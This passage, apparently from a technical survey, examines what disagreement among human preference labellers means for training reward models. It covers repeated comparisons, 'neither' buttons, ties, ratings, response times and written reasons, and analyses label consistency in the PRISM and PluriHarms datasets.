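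More labels of the same kind cannot reveal how labellers differ or how strongly they hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if labellers could report their rewards as numbers, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average despite the hidden context. This assumes that people can put numbers on their preferences and use the same scale. Aiyer and Shao prove that comparisons are enough to recover the ranking by average reward if the same person repeats them. Large public datasets seldom allow this. LM Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, had collected 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three votes each.

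## What binary choices cannot tell apart, and which extra questions can

When labellers split over two responses, the right remedy depends on why they split. If they were careless, the developer should average more labels or collect better ones. If they have different tastes, averaging hides the difference the developer most needs to know about, and it may be better to give different people different answers. If most of them had no preference and clicked something to reach the next item, the comparison probably doesn't belong in the dataset. The developer cannot work out which of these happened from anonymous choices, however many there are, but a few extra questions can at least partly settle it.

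### What the choices do record

Pukdee and colleagues start from the records and assume nothing about how people choose. Each record consists of a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the records determine one number, the share of their comparisons that A won. A training method that uses only the choices can learn at most these shares.

The Bradley–Terry model can match all the shares only if one could produce the same shares by drawing each winner from one pool of responses and each loser, independently, from another. Some datasets probably break this condition by design, for instance when a writer makes the winner by correcting the loser. More data does not help when the condition fails. In a simulation where the shares did not fit the model, the predicted choice rates were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points after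 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points where the shares did fit.

The records also contain nothing about pairs that nobody compared, so the reward model has to generalise. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. The model trained on UltraFeedback pairs was right 82.2% of the time. Two models trained mostly on safety comparisons were right 74.0% and 74.8% of the time, although they had learned reward gaps almost as large as the first model's.

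Suppose a developer has enough comparisons to know A's share exactly. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what that share reveals about the people behind it. In their model each labeller has a stable type $z$, which covers anything lasting, such as values, taste in style or a particular reading of the instructions. On any one occasion the labeller would answer A, B or "neither", where "neither" includes ties, refusals and cases where the person cannot compare the two. Score these answers $+1$, $-1$ and $0$. Let $m(z)$ be the average score that a labeller of type $z$ would give over many occasions, and $a(z)$ the chance that they answer "neither". Three quantities then describe the pair:

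$$\mu=\mathbb{E}[m(z)],\qquad \tau=\mathrm{Var}[m(z)],\qquad \alpha=\mathbb{E}[a(z)]$$

The average direction of preference, $\mu$, runs from $-1$ (everyone always prefers B) to $1$ (everyone always prefers A). Persistent disagreement, $\tau$, measures how much people's individual averages differ, so day-to-day changes in one person's preference don't add to it. The last quantity, $\alpha$, is the share of answers that express no strict preference.

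Most labelling screens have only two buttons, so a labeller who would have answered "neither" must click A or B. Saravanan and colleagues assume that such people pick each side with equal probability. A's share of the choices is then $(1+\mu)/2$, which depends on neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$. A 50/50 split means only that $\mu=0$, and very different groups of people could produce it:

| | Everyone is noisy | Two fixed camps | Nobody prefers either |
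|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of forced choices | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Persistent disagreement, τ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of "neither" answers, α | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that a labeller contradicts an earlier forced choice | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Remedy | Average out the noise | Model the camps separately | Ask a better question, or drop the pair |

All three groups produce identical data, so any rule for guessing which of two groups produced it will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of them.

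Noise and indifference differ less than the table suggests. A Bradley–Terry labeller who values two responses equally also chooses at random, and differs from an indifferent person only in never pressing a "neither" button. The contrast is clearer when labellers choose A over B 70% of the time. Everyone might lean towards A and pick B by mistake 30% of the time, or 40% of people might firmly prefer A while the other 60% don't care and choose at random.

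### How wide the range of explanations is

For a given $\mu$, Saravanan and colleagues prove that the other two quantities can take any non-negative values that satisfy both of these limits, and no others:

$$\alpha+|\mu|\le 1,\qquad \alpha+\tau+\mu^2\le 1$$

The limits on $\alpha$ and $\tau$ both follow from $|m(z)|\le 1-a(z)$, which holds because a labeller's score differs from zero only when they give a strict answer. Averaging over labellers gives $|\mu|\le 1-\alpha$, which is the limit on $\alpha$. Because $m(z)$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, we also have $m(z)^2\le |m(z)|\le 1-a(z)$. The average of $m(z)^2$ is $\mu^2+\tau$ by the definition of variance, so $\mu^2+\tau\le 1-\alpha$, which gives the limit on $\tau$.

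Every point inside the limits describes some possible population. At one extreme, all labellers are alike, with $m=\mu$ and $a=\alpha$, and persistent disagreement is zero. At the other, no labeller ever changes their answer. A share $\alpha$ answers "neither", a share $(1-\alpha+\mu)/2$ picks A and the rest pick B, which makes $\tau$ as large as the limit allows. Both populations have the same $\mu$ and $\alpha$, so mixing them in different proportions keeps $\mu$ and $\alpha$ fixed and can give $\tau$ any value between its extremes.

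A 70/30 split has $\mu=0.4$. The share of "neither" could be as high as 60%, and if that share is zero, persistent disagreement could be as high as 0.84. At 95/5, these limits fall to 10% and 0.19. The labels therefore leave the most room for rival explanations on the pairs where labellers disagree most.

### Asking the same labeller twice

If the same people answer the same comparison again, a developer can calculate persistent disagreement. Score two forced choices $+1$ or $-1$ each. The chance that they differ is half of one minus the average of their product. For two different labellers the product averages $\mu^2$. For one labeller answering twice, it averages $m(z)^2$, which over the whole population comes to $\mu^2+\tau$. Subtracting one chance from the other gives

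$$D_{\text{different people}}-D_{\text{same person}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

where each $D$ is a rate of disagreement. Persistent disagreement is therefore twice the gap between how often people disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves.

With a 70/30 split, two labellers disagree $2\times0.7\times0.3=42\%$ of the time. If people contradict their own earlier answers 22% of the time, then $\tau=2\times(0.42-0.22)=0.40$. If they contradict themselves 42% of the time, $\tau$ is zero, and a person's second answer predicts their first no better than a stranger's answer would.

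A value of 0.40 still fits more than one population. In one, 77% of labellers pick A about 87% of the time, and the other 23% pick B about 87% of the time. In another, 48% of labellers never change their answer, with 70% of them always picking A and 30% always picking B, while everyone else picks A at random 70% of the time. Both populations produce a 70/30 split and 22% self-contradiction. The repeated answers show how much people's leanings vary, but not how those leanings are distributed. Recovering actual groups of labellers takes richer data, such as rankings of three responses.

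The cause of the disagreement also remains open. Saravanan and colleagues point out that $\tau$ includes stable nuisances, such as a consistent difference in how two labellers read an ambiguous prompt. A habit of choosing the first response would also look like a lasting preference if the screen showed the pair in the same order both times, so the developer should shuffle the order.

The calculation assumes that a labeller's two answers are independent once their type is fixed, which could easily be false if people remember their first answer. Suppose everyone picks A at random 70% of the time, but half of them remember their first answer and repeat it. Then only 21% contradict themselves, and the formula gives $\tau=0.42$ when the true value is zero. Waiting longer between the two rounds reduces this problem, but it also gives people time to change their minds, which biases the estimate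 of $\tau$ downwards.

### Letting labellers answer "neither"

A "neither" button can separate people with no preference from people who choose at random. Asking the same question twice cannot, because both groups contradict themselves half the time. The share of people who press the button is $\alpha$, and the share who pick A minus the share who pick B is $\mu$. But the button gives no estimate of $\tau$, because nobody presses it whether everyone is noisy or people fall into two fixed camps. A developer needs both the button and the repeated question to determine all three quantities.

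Each question still narrows the range of the quantity it doesn't measure. If we know that $\tau=0.40$ for the 70/30 pair, at most 44% of answers can be "neither". If we know instead that a fifth of answers are "neither", $\tau$ can be at most 0.64.

The button also guards against mistaking which response people prefer. The analysis so far assumes that people with no preference split evenly when forced to choose. If they lean towards one side, A's share of the choices no longer determines $\mu$. For example, if 30% of labellers prefer B, 10% prefer A, and the other 60% have no preference and click the response on the left, which is always A, then A wins 70% of the comparisons even though three times as many labellers prefer B as prefer A. Randomising the order removes this lean, but it doesn't help if indifferent people default to, say, the longer response.

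A single button for both "These are equally good" and "I can't compare these" still combines two answers that call for different treatment. Saravanan and colleagues show that such a button reveals only the total share of labellers who give either answer. Separate buttons reveal the share for each. If labellers can answer "neither" and also repeat the comparison, the developer learns whether the same people keep abstaining and which way they lean when they do choose.

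### How many answers this takes

Saravanan and colleagues turn their results into a rule for choosing a remedy. The developer sets a threshold for $\alpha$ and another for $\tau$. If $\alpha$ is above its threshold, the developer asks for richer feedback or sets the pair aside. Otherwise the developer personalises when $\tau$ is above its threshold and averages out the noise when it is below. For $Q$ pairs, a margin $\Gamma$ (the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold) and a chance $\delta$ of making any mistake at all, it is enough to collect, for each pair,

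$$n_{\text{repeat}}\ge\frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta},\qquad n_{\text{single}}\ge\frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta},\qquad n_{\text{neither}}\ge\frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}$$

With 100 pairs, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the logarithm is 9.39. Each pair then needs about 30,000 people who each answer twice, 120,000 single labels and 1,900 answers from a screen with a "neither" button. The total is about 18 million answers.

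The formula would require about 20,000 repeats per pair, but the simulations in the same paper use at most 64. Each of 360 artificial pairs gets 512 single labels and between 2 and 64 answers of each new kind. Using repeats and the "neither" button together worked best. Repeats alone misclassified the pairs with many "neither" answers, and the button alone could not separate noisy pairs from divided ones. Even with 64 repeats, the sampling error in $\tau$ is about as large as the margin, and a normal approximation suggests that roughly 15% of the noisy pairs would look persistently divided.

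All the experiments in the paper are synthetic. The researchers generated the answers from the same constructions they used in the proofs and fitted no reward model. So the simulations check the algebra but leave open whether people behave like the model.

The formulas cover the worst case, so they overstate what is typically needed. For the 70/30 pair with 22% self-contradiction, about 260 repeats would be enough to estimate $\tau$ to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, if the developer already knew the 70% precisely. That is still far more than anyone collects for a single pair of chatbot responses.

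Repeats can also be used to estimate persistent disagreement across a whole dataset, which takes fewer labels per pair than estimating it for each pair. The gap formula holds for averages over pairs as well as for each pair, so no single pair needs many repeats. If disagreement occurred at the rates in the 70/30 example, a developer could estimate the average $\tau$ to within about 0.08 from 1,000 comparisons each answered twice by the same person and 1,000 each answered once by two different people. The developer could then tell whether personalising is worthwhile, but not which pairs to personalise.

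### Other questions a developer could ask

Repeats and a "neither" button reveal what kind of disagreement there is. They do not show how strongly anyone feels, which a developer also needs in order to estimate average reward. Several other kinds of feedback could help with that, at different prices:

| Feedback | What it adds | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | Which responses a person finds about equal | One more button | People also press it when they cannot compare, or to save effort |
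| Ratings | The size of the gap, and whether both responses are good or bad | A score for each response | People use the same scale differently |
| Strength slider | The size of the gap | A second judgment for each comparison | People judge their own certainty poorly, and scales differ here too |
| Response time | A hint of the size of the gap | A timestamp | Reading speed, text length and interruptions also change it |
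| Written reason | Why the person chose | Time to write it and time to read it | The stated reason may not be the real one |

**Ties.** Many developers discard pairs of similar quality. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, kept them and changed the labeller model instead. One of their two versions uses a 1967 formula by Rao and Kupper, in which a labeller declares a winner only when the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

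$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma(d-\theta),\qquad P(B\text{ wins})=\sigma(-d-\theta)$$

Here $d$ is A's reward minus B's, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Chen and colleagues set $\theta=\ln 3$, so that equally good responses tie half the time. With a reward gap of 1, A then wins about 48% of comparisons and B about 11%, and the rest are ties.

When the researchers added near-equal pairs to ordinary DPO training as if each had a clear winner, translation and summarisation got worse. With the new formulas, they could add the same pairs as ties without this loss, and the trained models stayed closer to the starting model. The researchers chose these ties by score instead of asking labellers. They used translations with nearly equal automatic quality scores, and summaries that an earlier DPO model scored almost the same. Ties declared by people could be harder to interpret, because the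 formula treats every tie as evidence of similar rewards. If a labeller declares a tie because one answer is more accurate and the other kinder, the model learns that the two have similar rewards, even though the labeller didn't mean that.

Ties carry a small amount of information about strength of preference. In the Pell Grant example with two buttons and logistic noise, the mention wins more often than it loses only if the nuisance to the majority is below about 0.51. With a tie button and the formula above, this limit rises to about 0.67, because more of the mildly annoyed majority declare a tie.

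**Ratings.** Because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large reward gaps, a developer would need hundreds of choices to tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 6, but one accurate rating could be enough. The known error guarantee for DPO worsens exponentially with the largest possible reward. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose methods that avoid this if the ratings are accurate, with some tolerance for noise. One method, ML-RDPO, adds to the DPO loss a penalty on the squared difference between the policy's implicit reward gap and the rated gap. A developer who trusts the ratings less gives the penalty less weight.

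In tests starting from three language models with seven or eight billion parameters, their two best methods had higher average win rates than DPO and the other methods they compared. But their example of a dataset with reliable ratings is UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored. GPT-4 is a single rater with a single scale, so good results with its ratings do not show that ratings from thousands of people would work as well.

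Human ratings also have a ceiling. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that least-squares regression on numerical rewards recovers the average, but this requires a scale wide enough to express how strongly people feel. Suppose customers rate the two Pell Grant responses from 1 to 5. The 80% who prefer leaving the grant out rate that response one point higher. The 20% who prefer mentioning it rate that response four points higher, the most the scale allows. The two responses then get the same average rating, although mentioning the grant has a true average reward 3.2 higher. A scale from 0 to 100 would do better here, if people used all of it.

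**Stated strength.** Asking how much better the chosen response is has the same limit, and there is little evidence so far that it helps. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method that can use any rough signal of preference strength. The method ranks each labeller's comparisons separately, from strongest to weakest, and trains the reward model to reproduce that order as well as the choices. So it does not matter if one labeller says "clearly better" more readily than another.

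Stated strength of preference was tested on MultiPref, whose labellers had marked each preference as slight or clear. Using it raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points over the standard fit, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two levels of strength may be too few, and a slider would offer more.

Agreement among the four labellers of each pair worked much better as the signal, gaining 3.0 points and matching the standard fit's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. However, agreement measures how one-sided the vote is rather than how strongly people feel, so a mild preference that everyone shares counts as strong, and an intense minority makes a pair look weak. Agreement could help a developer predict what most people choose, but it does not recover the average reward, which can't be read from the vote.

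### Response times

A developer can record how long each choice takes without asking anything extra, and in theory these times solve the problem that anonymous choices could not. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person weighing two options accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary at $+b$ or $-b$, and the side it reaches is the choice. The evidence drifts at a rate $v$, the person's reward for A minus their reward for B. The chance of choosing A is $\sigma(2bv)$, so the choices alone follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The times also indicate how strongly the person feels. When the reward gap is already large, a person who cares a hundred times more reaches the boundary about a hundred times sooner, while their choices barely change.

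The gap is easy to recover when one person repeats a choice many times, because it equals $b$ times the average choice (scored $+1$ or $-1$ as before) divided by the average time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the drift-diffusion model to groups of annotators who share a reward. It proves that a model given only binary labels as examples cannot adapt to every new person's reward, and that adding response times removes this obstacle.

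The same ratio fails when people differ. Take the earlier population, where one response is worth 3 more than the other to half the people and 1 less to the rest, so the average gap is 1. With $b=\tfrac12$, the gap estimated from choices alone is 0.45, and dividing the pooled average choice by the pooled average time gives 0.58. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) instead multiply each choice by a weight that is large for fast answers and shrinks towards zero for slow ones, then average the results. They prove that this average converges to the true average reward gap, even if each anonymous labeller answers only once. The developer can estimate $b$ from the fastest responses.

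Adding response times avoids the impossibility results for binary choices, but the method depends on everyone sharing the same boundary, which is the same as assuming that all labellers have the same rationality coefficient. If boundaries differ, a cautious person with strong feelings may answer as slowly as a hasty person with weak ones. The method also relies most on very fast answers, which are likely to include careless clicks.

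Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They compared the estimated preference weights with an average of separate estimates for each participant, on a scale where 1 means the weights point in the same direction. Their method, which uses response times, reached about 0.998, while the standard fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Response times helped, but the standard fit left little room for improvement. Each choice also involved only two amounts and a delay, which a person can take in quickly.

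Kaufmann and colleagues used response times to measure preference strength on MultiPref. Because comparing two chatbot answers involves reading several paragraphs, they grouped comparisons by text length. They also compared response times only within each annotator. The method still performed poorly, although in their simulations, where response times did depend on reward gaps, it had matched the standard fit with 61% to 83% of the data. They suspect the extra questions on MultiPref's form caused the poor result. The form asked annotators for the strength of each preference, separate judgments of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and a justification, and the recorded time included answering these questions as well as making the choice.

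### Written reasons

None of the numerical signals shows why two labellers consistently disagree. They may want different things, or one of them may think a question about "Python" is about the snake. Both cases raise $\tau$ equally. A short written reason could distinguish the two cases, so the developer would know whether to personalise the answer or clarify the prompt. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements they read to things like length, formatting and ambiguous prompts, so many reasons would probably be easy to sort.

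When asked to explain a choice they made on a hunch, people may give a respectable reason instead. Sorting thousands of free-text answers also requires more paid labour or another AI model. A developer could reduce this work by asking for reasons only on pairs where people consistently disagree with each other but each person gives the same answer when asked again. Recording the time of the click before the text box appears would keep writing time out of the response time.

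## Checking whether a label records a preference at all

Whether a disagreement between labellers reflects a mistake depends on what the developer wanted the labels for. Suppose 70% of labellers call a joke harmless and 30% call it offensive. If the developer asked them to apply a company policy, one of the two groups has probably misread it. If the developer wanted to know how the public would react, the 30% is part of the answer. Asking the same people again can show that the split is stable, but not whether it is a mistake.

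### What a label is for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labellers. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, so that their decision counts because of who they are, even if the designers disagree with it. Coyne compares labellers with authority to a "mini-legislature". He argues that they must be a random or representative sample of the public, and that the developer probably has to consent to their authority.

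| Role | Who should label | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Someone has misjudged what the designers want |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Someone is wrong about the fact |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community is divided, which is what the developer wanted to learn |
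| Authority | A random or representative sample | The group needs a fair way to settle the matter |

Published rates of agreement between labellers are a sensible quality check when labellers are meant to judge as the designers would or to report facts, but a poor one when they are meant to represent the public, because a representative sample should disagree wherever the public does.

Coyne finds that labellers had different roles in well-known projects. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they aligned InstructGPT to "our preferences, as the researchers", and they mostly turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 project let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this approach as a search for evidence.

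Labellers may not know which role they have. Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a labeller could interpret this by the company's policy, the community's standards or their own. If labellers interpret it differently, the dataset mixes answers to several questions, which could partly explain why agreement between them is often low.

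Coyne proposes collecting labels separately for each quality and choosing the labellers' role to suit it. Experts would check a medication dose, and the designers would decide whether the chatbot sounds excited or neutral. A sample of the community would judge whether repeating offensive song lyrics is offensive. A representative group with authority would decide whether the chatbot should answer a politically charged question at all. This costs more than a single pipeline, and Coyne concedes that someone still has to decide how much each quality counts.

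All of these roles assume that the labeller has made a judgement. A person who clicks at random doesn't extend anyone's judgement or provide any evidence. Their click could still count as a vote, as it would in an election, but it's hard to see why the designers should have to follow it.

### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether labels record preferences before working out how to combine them. They sort labels into four kinds, using about sixty years of research on surveys and decisions.

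A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Many seemed to have answered almost at random. Later survey research suggested that people answer without having an opinion to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

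A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence for this in 1995. People sometimes choose A over B but then give B the higher rating. They also choose differently when a "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate", which means the same thing. Constructed preferences still carry some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. But the choice may depend on something the reward model should not learn, such as the wording of the question.

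A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across wordings, fits with the person's other attitudes and predicts what they do. A label may instead record a measurement artefact, which comes from a fault in the task, such as a confusing scale or a response the labeller did not read.

Ghafouri and colleagues would drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct preferences, and repair the task where it produces artefacts. Methods for handling differences in values would then apply only to genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues also concede that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract political question, so Converse's results may not carry over to every labelling task.

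### Four consistency tests

A genuine preference should survive changes that don't matter. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose four tests of whether a labeller is consistent:

- **Over time:** the labeller judges the same item again later. Very different answers suggest a non-attitude.
- **Across wordings:** the labeller judges two versions of an item that mean the same thing. Different answers suggest a constructed preference.
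- **Across orders:** the labeller sees the same two responses in the opposite order. A change of choice suggests a shortcut, such as picking whichever comes first.
- **Across items:** the labeller judges several items that involve the same value. Unrelated answers suggest that the person has no settled position on it.

For choices, the score on the first three tests is the share of items on which the labeller gives the same answer both times:

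$$\text{consistency}_a=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[r_a(x,c_1)=r_a(x,c_2)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of items that labeller $a$ judged twice, $r_a$ is the labeller's answer, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two conditions, such as two dates or two wordings. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise. With two options, answering by coin toss would give a score near 0.5. For ratings, a developer can count two answers as matching if they are within, say, 15 points of each other.

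None of these tests detects labellers who interpret the question differently. Suppose one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own interpretation consistently and pass every test. Their disagreement would look persistent, and a developer might personalise the model when a clearer question would have been enough.

To find differences in how labellers interpret the criteria, a developer can interview them or use a statistical check called differential item functioning, which looks for questions that people from different groups answer differently even when their other answers are alike. Interpretation and preference are hard to separate, though, because someone who reads "helpful" as "supportive" may well want supportive answers.

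### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. Up to four models answered the opening prompt. After that, participants saw two responses at a time, both from the model they had rated highest.

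Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of ratings that the same person had given to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points.

That figure does not measure how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers matched the prompts and not the responses. Someone who rates one response 80 and another response to the same prompt 40 is doing the task as asked. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. The rate also varied with which pairs were compared. It was 54.9% in a wider pool of 43,933 pairs with the same similarity threshold, probably because most of those pairs were different responses to one prompt.

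The stricter analysis covers the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. Their scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these cases by reading them:

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
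| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63 and 85 |

These examples show that large contradictions happen, but not how common they are, since the researchers picked only cases with a gap of at least 15 points.

Some of the "repeats" may also have been rated at the same time, since two samples from one model can easily be the same greeting, and PRISM would show them together. The matching did not require the earlier conversation to be the same, so identical replies may have deserved different scores. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which might mean the rater left the slider in the middle.

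Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their classification depends on their own judgement. They called a case a non-attitude largely when they could not imagine anyone having a stable preference about it. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in this class, and they treat that pattern as support for their categories. But they classified cases partly by type of content, so their method partly produced the pattern. The other seven non-attitudes involved factual questions, and none involved contested values. If non-attitudes are mostly about small talk, a developer can remove much of the problem by not asking people to rate greetings.

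### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains ratings of prompts without responses. In it, 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar prompts, using a looser similarity threshold than for PRISM. In 240 of 673 cases (35.7%), the person's two ratings were at least 15 points apart.

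However, similar prompts may not be equally harmful. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each starting prompt, from completely benign to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them. Some similar prompts may therefore differ in harm by design. The 673 cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged just three of those pairs equivalent. In one of the other pairs, the first prompt is about how a school records grades and the second is about what personal details it records. Their average ratings were 28 and 51, which suggests that people noticed the difference.

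The three equivalent pairs give better evidence. People's two ratings of a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. The gap was more than 30 points in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about finding software vulnerabilities, and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0.

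A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might disagree. In one pair judged equivalent, the first prompt asks how to raise a reactor's reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second asks for a plan to maximise power output. The first got an average rating 15 points higher. Either the wording swayed people or they saw a real difference in danger. For the four pairs that were not equivalent, 7.9% of people rated the supposedly less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher than the other.

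Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms directly measures how stable comparisons are. If a labeller in a worse mood scores both responses 20 points lower, the same response still wins. But when two scores are close, a small change in one can reverse the choice.

### What filtering changes

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent labellers affect the overall harm ratings. They split the PluriHarms labellers into two halves by consistency, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. If that gap comes from unreliable answers, the errors do not cancel out, and averaging everyone's ratings makes prompts look safer than they are.

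Their measure of inconsistency makes this hard to conclude. For each labeller $a$ and each theme $t$, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t}=\frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of as many of } a\text{'s ratings, drawn at random}}$$

and averaged it over themes. The ratings within a theme are of different prompts, which may differ in how harmful they are. Suppose five privacy prompts run from innocent to alarming. A labeller who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 will tend to look inconsistent, while one who rates all five around 80 because they mention privacy will look consistent. The measure may partly record how carefully people distinguish between prompts. Dividing by each person's overall variance corrects for people who use more of the scale, but not for this.

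The paper claims that removing the less consistent labellers changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five labellers for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. In their detailed results, the verdict changed on 17 of 150 prompts (11%) when all five labellers came from the more consistent half, and on 11 (7%) when all five came from the less consistent half. The published 18.6% matches only the sum of these two results.

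Some verdicts would probably change even if the researchers split the labellers at random. This is especially likely here because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

Filtering could also remove a point of view. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal people gave lower ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predict who is inconsistent, so their filter would not single out a demographic group, but it would remove many lenient raters. That might be acceptable if labellers stand in for designers who are strict, but if the labellers have authority, the filter changes whose judgments count.

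Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting labels this way improves a reward model. So far, their evidence supports adding repeats to a dataset more than removing labellers from it.

### Unnoticed errors

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether labellers notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After four of these comparisons, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why they chose it. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

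The 91% of labels may still record real preferences, because people made their choice before the swap and may have forgotten their preference or not bothered to defend it. Some gave reasons that fitted their original choice without mentioning the swap. The experiment is stronger evidence against relying on written reasons than against using the labels, since people can give a sensible reason for a choice they never made.

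Wu also showed that accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual test of a reward model, may not reveal bad labels. Reversing a random 10% of the training labels lowered this accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% reversed, the smaller of Wu's two reward models was still right more than 61% of the time.

A short calculation explains why. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed at random, a choice rate of $p$ becomes

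$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)$$

With $p=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the new rate is 0.66. The fitted reward gap falls from 2.20 to 0.66, but accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward, and that does not change. In Wu's experiments, reversing 16% of labels halved the average gap for the smaller model, and reversing 33% halved it for the larger one.

Purely random answers are therefore less harmful than they sound, at least for deciding which of two responses is better, but answers that follow a pattern do more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels for which a clean reward model scored the two responses closest together, the smaller model's choice changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest gaps in score. The experiment probably overstates the damage from labellers without a preference, who would pick the wrong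 side only about half the time. But if they all default to the longer response, the reward model will learn to score longer responses higher.

### Objections to checking labels

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different kinds of answer need different treatment, so it isn't enough to improve the noise model by giving each labeller their own reliability or letting some items be noisier than others. They say a single noise term can't distinguish an answer with no information from one that is informative only under a particular wording. They add that inconsistency leans towards lenient harm ratings, which ordinary noise would not do.

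The first part of the reply seems right for answers that depend on wording. It is less convincing for random answers, because a simple extra term can represent them, such as the 10% chance of a random choice that Christiano and colleagues used. The second part relies on the doubtful measure of inconsistency. In any case, a richer model needs data that can separate these kinds of answer, so the objection also supports collecting repeated and reworded items.

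Contradictory labels may also come from inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. But passing an occasional check does not prove that someone read every item, and some of the paper's own examples look like inattention. A developer could get some evidence from how the contradictions are distributed. Carelessness is the likelier cause if a few labellers contradict themselves on everything, but if many careful labellers contradict themselves on the same items, they probably have no stable preference about those items.

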